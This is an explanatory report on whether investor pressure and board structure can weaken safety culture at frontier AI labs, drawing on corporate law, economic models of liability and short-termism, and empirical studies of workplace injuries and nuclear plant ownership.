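# Can board composition and investor pressure erode safety culture at frontier AI labs?

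## The question, the terms and the chain from investors to engineers

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The labs depend on investors for money and on a board of directors to oversee their managers. People disagree about whether investors and directors can make a lab less careful about safety, and about which forms of ownership and control would prevent this. No study appears to have measured the effect directly at AI labs, so any answer has to draw on theory, on other industries and on what the labs have published.

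The question matters more now because so much money is involved. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and both said they would put safe development ahead of returns. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, raised another $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Investors who supply that much money almost always expect a large return. Anthropic told these same investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

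OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO in 2026. He said that events in AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI had to be free to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also mentions choppy markets and an earlier report that OpenAI was leaning towards delay in June, so safety was probably not the only reason. Still, Altman was assuming that public shareholders would make some safety decisions harder, which is the claim at issue here.

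### What a board does and whom it serves

A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executives' pay, and approves the budget and the largest transactions. It leaves daily management to the executives. Most boards mix executives with independent directors, who hold no management post and have no material business tie to the company. Some also admit board observers, who attend meetings but cannot vote.

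Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, so whoever holds most of the votes can choose the board. A company can separate control from financial interest by issuing classes of stock with different voting and economic rights. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for instance, the class that elects a majority of the directors carries no right to profits, while the company's strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. An investor without votes can still press a company by declining to fund it again or by selling its shares.

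Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it is run for. Whom it is run for depends on its legal form. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where a company can be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit has no shareholders.

| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
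|---|---|---|---|
| Whom directors serve | Shareholders; other interests count only where serving them also benefits shareholders | A balance of shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected, and the stated public benefit | The charitable purpose |
| Who elects directors | Shareholders | Shareholders | Usually the sitting directors, or members if there are any |
| Who can sue over that duty | A shareholder, usually on the company's behalf | Shareholders with 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million of it if that is less | Mainly the state attorney general |

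In daily business, the first two columns differ less than they appear to. Delaware judges rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in a decision, so the board of an ordinary corporation can spend heavily on safety as long as it can argue that an accident would cost shareholders more. The ordinary duty constrains directors more when someone wants to buy the company, because they must then seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon*. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

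A public benefit corporation escapes that rule, so its board has legal cover to spend shareholders' money on safety, but a board that would rather not has little to fear from a court. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is meant to help, and those people cannot sue. Directors satisfy their duty to balance interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. The company must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. Shareholders in a very large listed company need only a small stake to sue ($2 million of stock, which is a millionth of a company worth $2 trillion, where 2% would be $40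 billion), but they have to want to bring the case. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that since 2020 a company has been able to drop the status without the supermajority vote that Delaware used to require.

Some companies combine the forms. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the public benefit corporation beneath it, under terms agreed with state attorneys general. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change those terms should its structure hold down the price of an IPO.

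### Safety culture, safety investment and safety outcomes

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". It divided safety culture into a framework, which is management's responsibility, and the way staff at all levels respond to that framework. Boards and investors influence safety culture through the framework. At the policy level, the group expected adequate resources, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and a written commitment that safety would override production and project schedules if necessary.

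For a working list of components, the one that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses is convenient. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* describes a shared commitment by leaders and staff to emphasise safety over competing goals, and breaks it into nine traits:

- leadership safety values and actions
- problem identification and resolution
- personal accountability
- work processes
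- continuous learning
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communications
- a respectful work environment
- a questioning attitude

Two of these traits come up in almost every account of an organisation that went wrong. The first is what the NRC calls an environment for raising concerns, where people feel free to speak up without fear of retaliation. The second is a questioning attitude, which means that people keep challenging existing conditions to find what might lead to error.

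The IAEA's group admitted that there was no consensus on the meaning of safety culture, and expected every organisation to reply that it already did what the group described. Decades later, *What is safety culture?*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, still reports no universal definition or model. For judging a lab, it is enough to define safety culture more narrowly as the shared habits that determine how the organisation treats hazards, including whether staff can report bad news and stop work.

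Safety investment, meaning the staff, computing power, money and time that a company devotes to finding and reducing the harm its product could do, is easier to count than safety culture. The IAEA's group included adequate resources in its idea of culture, but there are good reasons to separate the two. In the foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002), the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called engineered safeguards and formal systems essential and the commitment of the workforce equally important. A company can buy the safeguards without winning the commitment. The NRC (2011) described security officers at an American nuclear plant who slept in a "ready room" while on shift. The plant had guards on duty but lacked management oversight, proper training and a questioning attitude, and there were barriers to raising concerns.

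The same could happen at an AI lab. Suppose a lab doubles its safety team's computing power in the same year that managers deny a promotion to an engineer who delayed a launch. Its investment in safety has risen while its safety culture has weakened. Safety outcomes, meaning the harm that actually occurs, may not change for years because serious accidents are rare. If the yearly chance of a disaster doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance of ten years without one falls only from about 90% to about 82%. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that a company has not become more careless.

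### From the source of money to the habits of staff

If investors do erode safety culture, they do it through a series of steps, each of which leaves its own evidence. Their influence would pass from the supply of capital to the board seats and terms they obtain, then to the choice and pay of executives, to budgets and deadlines, and finally to what ordinary staff learn is rewarded.

Funders differ in what they want and how soon they want it. A venture capital fund has to return money to its own backers within a set period, a cloud company may want a customer for its data centres, and shareholders in a listed company can sell on any day. Erosion of safety culture would begin with a lab growing more dependent on money that funders can withdraw quickly, or on a next funding round that requires fast revenue growth.

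Those who fund a start-up usually get a say in how it is run. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture investors insist on board seats to reduce their risk, take preferred shares with special privileges, and together often hold most of the votes. Lenders can also gain control. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to foreign students, ran short of cash after a failed share sale. In return for rescue money, two existing lenders obtained the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over the hiring and firing of managers. They could also convert their debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round, which would have raised their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent directors who had approved the deal. Cooley reports that a Delaware court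 dismissed the case in July 2026 because the legal protection for balancing decisions covered those directors. The same rule protects boards that resist investors. At an AI lab, signs of similar pressure would be new rights for funders to appoint directors or block spending, the departure of directors with safety expertise, or a safety committee losing its power to delay a release.

A board dominated by investors can then choose the managers. Fan and Nguyen list the hiring and firing of senior executives, pay, stock options and the budget among the matters that such investors influence. Signs of this influence would include bonuses tied to revenue or launch dates with no safety condition, and a head of safety who no longer reports to the chief executive. Investors can sometimes influence managers without controlling the board, because executives who hold a lot of stock lose wealth when its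 price falls.

The pressure reaches teams through budgets and deadlines. The IAEA's group wanted enough experienced people for safety work to proceed "without undue haste or pressure", and a lab could apply the same test to itself. Signs of failure would include shorter testing before each release, launches before evaluations are finished, and a falling share of computing power for safety research. The share matters because it can fall even when total safety spending rises every year, if the company is growing much faster.

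Staff are at the end of the chain, and they watch what happens to their colleagues. According to Power Magazine, people in the nuclear industry call it a "chilling effect" when workers believe that managers discourage safety concerns, and a "chilled work environment" when a whole group has become reluctant to speak. The most obvious sign is a drop in internal reports, but a safer company would also have less to report. A drop is stronger evidence of a chilling effect when outsiders keep finding problems that insiders did not raise, or when people voice their concerns only after they resign.

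The influence can stop at any of these links. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore an investor, and a stubborn chief executive can protect a testing schedule. An investor who fears lawsuits or a ruined reputation can also ask for more caution than the managers want.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Seeing all these signs at one lab would still not show that investors were responsible, because new investment usually coincides with other changes. Fan and Nguyen describe how the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a race among AI start-ups and another among venture firms to fund them. A lab that cut its testing time the following year may have been obeying its new shareholders or reacting to a rival, and it might have done the same with no outside shareholders. Competition would put pressure on a nonprofit lab too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute,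 suggested in the Associated Press story published by ABC News that competition from permissive Chinese models could lead American labs to rethink their guardrails.

Rapid growth and changes of leadership also make it harder to isolate investors' effect on safety culture. A company that hires thousands of people in a few years dilutes its old habits whoever owns it. A new chief executive may bring in new investors and new priorities together, and a company that has already decided to move faster will look for backers who agree. Causes can be hard to separate even in a single episode. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors pressed for his return, but so did nearly all of the company's employees, and the board's reversal cannot be attributed to the investors alone.

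The most useful comparisons are between companies that face the same competition under different owners. Statistical studies in other industries make such comparisons, often using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in companies affected by an event with the change in unaffected companies. These studies can measure injuries and accidents, but they seldom measure culture. Economic theory can show when an investor would gain from less safety, though not how often that happens. Investigators of particular failures, such as Boeing's, can trace a decision from the boardroom to the factory floor, but they mostly study organisations where something went wrong. The labs' own charters, filings and safety policies show who holds power and what the labs have promised. They show much less about what an engineer expects to happen after asking for a delay.

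## Theories of why investor pressure would cut safety, and why it might not

The simplest reason an investor might want less safety is that other people would bear most of the damage. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a company can pay its victims only what it has. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes the care people and companies take.

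### Harm that exceeds what a company can pay

In the model, a company spends x on care. More care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm L, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best amount for society minimises x + p(x)L. At that amount, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than L instead minimises x + p(x)y, if it is indifferent to risk and the law makes it pay for every accident it causes. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. A company with very few assets spends nothing on care, and above that point its spending on care rises with its assets.

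The same limit also encourages companies to take on activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses and spends too little on its safety.

A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Delaying a release for more testing would cost an AI lab $5 billion and cut the chance of a $1,000 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The lab can lose at most $100 billion.

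| Expected harm, $ billion | Release now | Delay | Gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Part the company pays | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Part other people bear | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose a delay would cost $5 billion and benefit society by $10 billion, but benefit shareholders by only $1 billion. A board that serves only shareholders would refuse the delay.

A board that also cares about outsiders might accept the delay. If it counts each dollar of harm that the company cannot pay for as w dollars, the delay is worth 1 + 9w to it, and it accepts when 1 + 9w is at least 5, which means w is at least 4/9. The directors would have to give strangers' losses nearly half the weight they give shareholders' losses. A public benefit corporation's directors may lawfully do this, but under current law almost nobody can make them.

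Shareholders would also accept the delay if the company had more to lose. With $500 billion at stake instead of $100 billion, the delay would save them $5 billion, enough to cover its cost. By this logic, a lab should become more careful as it becomes more valuable, provided that an accident would destroy that value and that the possible harm does not grow as fast.

Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, which Shavell found gives a stronger incentive to take care. If courts treated the delay as proper care, it would remove all of the lab's $2 billion expected liability instead of half. The board would still refuse to delay, but $250 billion at stake would now be enough for it to agree.

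Compulsory insurance could strengthen the lab's reason to wait or remove it. Suppose the lab had to insure the full $1,000 billion. An insurer that could check the testing would charge a fair premium of $20 billion without the delay and $10 billion with it, so the board would accept the delay. If the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way, and the lab would lose even the $1 billion incentive it had to wait. In Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the result again depends on whether insurers can observe care. Courts or legislators could also extend liability to other parties who have assets and can control the company, such as a parent company or a large shareholder. An investor with board seats would then have a reason to use them to promote safety.

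This argument applies even without outside investors. A founder who owned the entire lab through a limited company would face the same $5 billion cost and $1 billion saving. Outside investors make a difference if they care less than the founder about the other $900 billion, or if they can punish a founder who cares about it.

### Safety work that outsiders cannot see

The imaginary board refused the delay because it would have been bad for shareholders overall. Managers may also skip safety work that would benefit shareholders, if the people who judge their performance cannot see that work.

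Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee whose tasks compete for the same hours, with some tasks easier to measure than others. If the employer pays a bonus only for the measured task, the employee shifts hours to it until the unmeasured task gets little or no attention. Without a bonus, employees who find some effort agreeable will still do a reasonable day's work and have no reason to neglect either task. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better with a flat salary. In the model, this is why employers pay fixed wages even where output can be measured well and employees respond strongly to bonuses.

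A lab can easily measure launch dates and revenue, but not the accidents its evaluations prevent. A bonus for launching on time would discourage engineers from looking for reasons to delay, even if nobody on the board wanted that. A bonus for safety would not easily fix this, because the company would have to tie it to something countable, such as the number of tests completed, and staff could then earn it by running many easy tests.

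Investors can set off the same process at the level of the whole company. Aghion and Stein (2008) treated a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitasking problem, in which investors can shift their emphasis from one to the other. Neither growth nor margins measures safety. An investor who switched from rewarding growth to rewarding margins might lead a lab to slow its launches but also cut its testing budget.

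Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argued that managers have reason to give up good investments to raise current earnings even when investors are not deceived. In his model, part of a company's earnings lasts and part is luck, and investors use current earnings to forecast later ones. A manager can raise current earnings by giving up investments that would pay off next year. Investors cannot see which investments the manager has dropped, but they expect this behavior and discount reported earnings accordingly. If a manager resisted, investors would still apply the discount, and the company would look worse than it was. Every manager therefore inflates earnings, a situation Stein compared to the prisoner's dilemma.

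The model gives the return that a manager will demand before making an investment that outsiders cannot see. If h is that return, r the normal return on the stock, s the share of their stock that managers expect to sell soon, and a the weight that investors give to the latest earnings, then

1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − s)] × [1 + sa/r]

When s is zero, managers demand only the normal return. With r at 10%, s at 5% and a at 0.2, they demand about 27% and turn down anything that would earn less. The effect grows when a takeover is likely or when the company must soon sell new shares. A company with plenty of cash can ignore its share price.

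This suggests that a lab under pressure would first cut the safety spending that investors cannot easily see, such as an extra week of engineers' time on a worrying test result. Investors could see a named safety institute with a published budget, just as they can see a new factory, so the lab might keep or even enlarge that part of its safety work.

This pressure may not reach AI labs through earnings. Stein expected a weaker effect at start-ups, because investors can learn little about their future from current earnings. Investors in a loss-making lab probably watch revenue growth and the quality of its latest model instead, but managers could inflate those signals too by releasing models early. A lab that has to raise tens of billions of dollars at a time also has a strong interest in its current valuation, which makes the problem worse.

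Other economists drew the opposite conclusion. Michael Jensen, whose argument Stein set out to answer, thought that stock market pressure disciplined managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money on themselves, and that managers were short-sighted when they cared too little about the share price. Jensen pointed out that share prices tended to rise when companies announced new investment. Stein replied that prices would also rise if managers approved only exceptionally good projects. That reply is sound, but it also shows how hard the theory is to test, since the neglected investments are by assumption the ones that company accounts do not reveal.

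### Small steps towards the limit

The models so far describe deliberate choices. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone choosing it. Jens Rasmussen, who had worked for decades on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured staff as moving around in a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company fails financially, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work becomes unsafe.

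Managers press staff to avoid financial failure, and staff avoid overwork by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move staff closer to the safety limit. People vary their methods a little every day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and the two pressures turn this variation into a steady drift toward that limit. Layers of protection can hide the drift. If staff weaken one of several safeguards, no accident follows because the others still hold, and each department sees only its own harmless shortcut.

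Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had reduced its stability. Time pressure, the crew's working patterns and a transfer to a port with a different berth had changed how it docked. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down. An ordinary slip by one person was enough to cause the disaster, and if that slip hadn't happened, another would probably have caused it later.

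An investor in such a company can weaken safety without asking for less of it, by continually asking for lower costs or faster work while nobody pushes back as steadily. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns counter this pressure only while they last. He had more hope for showing people where the limit of safe operation is and letting them practise working near it. That is difficult at an AI lab, because nobody knows exactly how much testing a new model needs.

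His account is qualitative and draws on accidents that had already happened, so it doesn't show how many companies under the same pressure stayed well clear of the limit. Ownership also plays only a small part in it. He mentioned a marine official who expected ships to become less safe because banks and investors were replacing shipping professionals as operators, but he also counted Chernobyl, a Soviet state plant with no shareholders, among his examples of drift.

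### Whether a company that cares will stay that way

Some founders would give the $900 billion a weight of 4/9 or more. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, asked whether companies with such founders would keep doing so after going public. They assumed that many shareholders have a conscience but act on it only when they feel responsible for the decision.

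In one of their examples, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Shareholders would vote for the clean option if the weight they give the pollution is above 5/6, which is the profit given up ($50) divided by the harm avoided ($60). The weight of 4/9 for the AI lab comes from the same rule, with 5 − 1 as the profit given up and 9 as the harm avoided. A bidder who cares only about money then offers $120 for the clean company and says he will force out any remaining shareholders at $110 if he gains control. A small shareholder reasons that one sale will not decide the outcome, and that $120 is better than both the $100 market value if the bid fails and the $110 if it succeeds. Everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bidder, and he makes $30 by polluting.

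Nobody has the same incentive to buy a polluting company and clean it up. A buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 after the cleanup. Takeovers therefore push companies only toward polluting, and boards that fear a takeover may choose to pollute before one happens. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift".

They thought it still applied only in part. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and most companies can adopt a "poison pill", a defence that in effect makes a bidder first win a shareholder vote, in which shareholders can act on their conscience. They thought some drift remained because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

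Hart and Zingales discussed how a founder could protect a company's mission by keeping control through special voting shares, writing the mission into the charter, or appointing a like-minded board that chooses its own successors. They doubted that courts would enforce a mission, so they wondered how well benefit corporations would work. They argued that boards that choose their own successors usually stay true to a charity's founder, but in a business also protect incompetent managers. They preferred to let shareholders vote on major policy questions. In their theory, the danger comes from shareholders who can sell their shares but are never consulted, so taking votes away from shareholders could silence those who would have accepted the delay.

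*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic but attributed the pressure to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and the technology companies that supplied computing power. Both AI companies had weakened their shareholders but given these groups large stakes in future profits. An ordinary shareholder can only sell or sue, whereas engineers can resign together and a supplier can withhold its servers. According to the chapter, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its staff could have lost a lot of money when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

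The chapter usefully corrects the idea that investors are always outsiders, but its account of motive is much weaker and explicitly speculative. Employees who threatened to leave may have been protecting their shares, but they may equally have trusted Altman or thought the board had acted badly. Employees can also use their power to support safety, since researchers who are hard to replace can refuse to work on a reckless release. The chapter also described two private companies without scattered shareholders. Anthropic's listing has since brought back the kind of investors Hart and Zingales had in mind, although those investors do not elect a majority of its board.

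Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer made a more hopeful argument in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). A nonprofit's managers cannot pay themselves its surplus. They can enjoy it only through benefits such as better offices or an easier job, which they value less than cash, so they gain less by cutting quality in ways that customers cannot check. Customers who understand this will trust them more, so even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit. If the managers of the imaginary lab valued the $4 billion saved by refusing the delay at half its face value, they would accept the delay with a weight of 2/9 instead of 4/9.

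Glaeser and Shleifer's argument applies less well to AI labs for two reasons. First, in their setting, the customers or donors who benefit from the commitment reward it with their money, but most of the people an AI disaster would hurt pay the lab nothing. Second, a nonprofit has no shares to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how OpenAI's founders concluded that they could not compete without far more capital and set up for-profit subsidiaries. Investors and staff then received stakes in those subsidiaries, which restored much of the profit motive that the nonprofit form had removed.

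### Why investors might demand more safety

An accident can cost investors a great deal, even if it harms other people more, because it can bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead a government to shut a product down. Impatient investors should care about this too, as long as traders can see the danger. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the reasoning for a perfect market. When a company makes a good long-term investment, its share price rises immediately, so even a trader who sells next week gains. A safety programme that prevented expensive accidents would be such an investment.

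Managers can also be more reckless than their investors. A chief executive who wants to be remembered for building the first superhuman system may accept risks that a pension fund would not. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that leading AI companies let unelected directors override shareholders' interests in pursuit of a social mission. Their complaint is about shareholders, but it also bears on safety, because directors whom shareholders cannot remove may be careless. Hart and Zingales called it a legitimate worry that managers could pass off self-interest as ethics.

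Diversified owners have a further reason for caution. Hart and Zingales mention research in which shareholders with broad portfolios care about the combined value of everything they own. Suppose the same funds held equal percentages of the imaginary lab and of every other listed company. They would then bear any of the $900 billion that fell on those companies. If $400 billion of it did, the delay would save them $5 billion in all, and they would accept it even if they cared only about their own returns. But a portfolio's value reflects deaths, and losses to governments and to people who own no shares, only indirectly.

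Diversification can also make investors bolder. A venture fund spreads its money over many companies and relies on one or two enormous successes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that this gives the fund a reason to encourage high-risk strategies. The failure of one lab would hardly matter to such a fund if the damage stayed inside the lab. Broad ownership should therefore make investors more cautious about disasters that spread through the economy and less cautious about gambles that can ruin only one company.

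Whether investors want more safety or less depends mostly on the kind of harm. They have good reason to demand protection when the harm is visible, a court or the public can trace it to the company, it would come while they still own the shares, and the company could pay for it. A theft of customer data meets all four conditions. A model that helps someone develop a biological weapon might meet none of them. The help might go unnoticed at the time, investigators may be unable to tell which lab's model was involved, the attack could come years later, and the damage could exceed the lab's total assets.

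Investors' incentive to delay shrinks further when more than one of these conditions fails. In the example, delaying saved shareholders $1 billion. With only a 50% chance that the harm would be traced to the lab, the expected saving would fall to $0.5 billion. If the harm were also ten years away and investors discounted the future at 10% a year, that saving would be worth about $0.2 billion today. The benefit to the victims would be almost as large as before. The same investors could therefore raise a lab's spending on security and reliability while cutting its work on rare catastrophes. Evidence from other industries, such as the sale of nuclear plants to private owners, should also be applied to AI labs with caution, because a reactor that stops running loses money the same day.

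### Racing between labs

A lab may also refuse the delay because a competitor would not wait. Suppose a rival would use the pause to release an equally dangerous system, restoring 60% of the risk that the delay had removed. The delay would then reduce expected harm by $4 billion instead of $10 billion. Even an owner who counted harm to strangers in full would not pay $5 billion for that, unless much of the $5 billion was profit that would go to the rival instead. A rule or agreement that bound both labs could solve this problem, but changing the owner of one lab would not.

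Hart and Zingales briefly considered competition and found that it does not always drive out good behaviour. When many companies compete and prices fall, the dirty option earns less, so a shareholder with a conscience gives up less by rejecting it. For example, if a company can make ten units at a cost of $5 each by the dirty method or $8 each by the clean one, choosing the clean method reduces its profit by $30 when each unit sells for $12. At a price of $6, the clean company would have to close, but it would give up only $10 in profit. This is unlikely to reassure managers and staff who want their company to survive. With only two competitors the choice is harder, because the clean company may lose the whole market to a rival that then does more damage. Hart and Zingales left open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Labs that justify building dangerous systems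 by saying that less careful rivals would otherwise lead are in effect answering that it is.

Racing between labs and investor pressure can strengthen each other. A lab in a race needs computing power more urgently, so it depends more on the investors who can pay for it, and their money speeds up the race. An investor with large stakes in two rival labs might instead want both to slow down, though that shared interest could also lead to higher prices.

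Competition between labs and investor pressure should still affect safety at different times. If competition drives the cuts, labs should reduce testing when a rival pulls ahead, whoever owns them. If investors have a separate effect, a lab's conduct should change after a large funding round or a stock market listing, even when its competitors have done nothing new.

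## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety in other industries

Researchers have looked for changes like these in industries that record injuries and accidents, with conflicting results. Workers get hurt more often at companies straining to meet a profit forecast, but less often after a private equity firm buys the company and takes it private. Nursing-home patients die more often under private equity ownership.

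### Profit forecasts and injuries at work

Analysts forecast listed companies' quarterly earnings per share, and investors can react sharply when a company falls slightly short. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether managers' efforts to avoid a shortfall make workers less safe. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the study used 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, covering 2002 to 2011. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had collected the records.

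Caskey and Ozel sorted the companies by how their earnings compared with the forecast. They focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because some of these would have fallen short without a special effort. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a raw median of 4.24 injuries per 100 workers for workplaces in this group, compared with 3.69 at all other companies. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%.

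Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. At companies that met or just beat the forecast, a 10% rise in output per worker was associated with about 1% more injuries than the same rise at other companies. Faster work and longer hours leave employees less time for precautions and rest. Injuries also rose as these companies cut their discretionary spending. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a broad measure of overheads instead, and the link to training or supervision is an inference.

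A surge in orders is an unlikely explanation for the result. It would raise output, profits and injuries together, so companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, but they had fewer. It is harder to rule out that some badly run companies both end up close to their forecasts and injure more people. The sorting is also crude, because some companies beat a forecast by a cent without trying, while others strained and still missed. This probably makes the measured difference too small.

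Finance chiefs have admitted to the kind of behaviour that this result implies. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. In the survey, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. According to a 2005 version of the paper, most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast, which is close to what Stein's model predicts. But the questions were about earnings, not safety, and people may not do what they say in a survey.

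The executives' reasons bear on whether changing managers' pay would solve the problem. Graham and colleagues found that 86.3% of executives at listed companies wanted to meet earnings targets to build credibility with the capital market, and 82.2% to support the share price. Only 40.1% mentioned employees' bonuses. Many were worried about their careers, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." At private companies, only 39.1% mentioned the share price, but 69.6% wanted to avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 26.5% at listed companies. A company that stays private may therefore face less pressure from the stock market but more from its lenders.

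Later researchers have found similar patterns with other kinds of pressure and harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injuries were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. In another study, American companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to their earnings forecasts than in quarters when they were far from them. Government ownership did not prevent this pattern in China, where state-owned companies also released more toxic gas when they were under pressure to deliver earnings.

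Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied workers' safety complaints, which are closer to safety culture than injury counts are. They found more complaints where unemployment benefits were higher, presumably because losing a job would cost workers less. If so, engineers who would forfeit valuable stock by leaving an AI lab might be less likely to complain, although they could also find new jobs more easily than most factory workers.

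Attention from the stock market can also make companies safer. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (*Management Science*), Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. The link was stronger for analysts based near the workplace, in companies with weak internal governance, and in industries with few union members. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Analysts choose which companies to follow, so it is hard to be sure whether their coverage reduces injuries or safer companies attract more analysts.

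These findings are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's because the studies measured different things. A company can have many analysts and still be far from its forecast in most quarters. Analysts who ask about accidents may encourage managers to prevent them, but managers are also tempted to cut corners on safety when they can only just meet those analysts' forecasts. At an AI lab, the effect of analysts would depend largely on whether they asked about testing and incidents or only about revenue.

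### Nuclear plants under new owners

Following the same workplace before and after a change of owner is a better test than comparing different companies. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

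*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied the sales using difference-in-differences. Suppose the sold reactors averaged 1.0 emergency shutdowns a year before the sales and 0.6 afterwards. If shutdowns at unsold reactors also fell, say from 1.0 to 0.8, because of better equipment or stricter rules, then the sales did not cause the whole drop. The method subtracts the change at the unsold reactors (−0.2) from the change at the sold ones (−0.4), which gives an estimated effect of −0.2. The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the sales.

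Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, fewer unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, and lower radiation exposure among workers. Such events are rare, so the estimates were imprecise.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.4 million in sales each day it is shut. Good maintenance prevents both accidents and lost sales. In line with this, NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* reports that the reactors' operating efficiency rose 10 percentage points after deregulation and consolidation.

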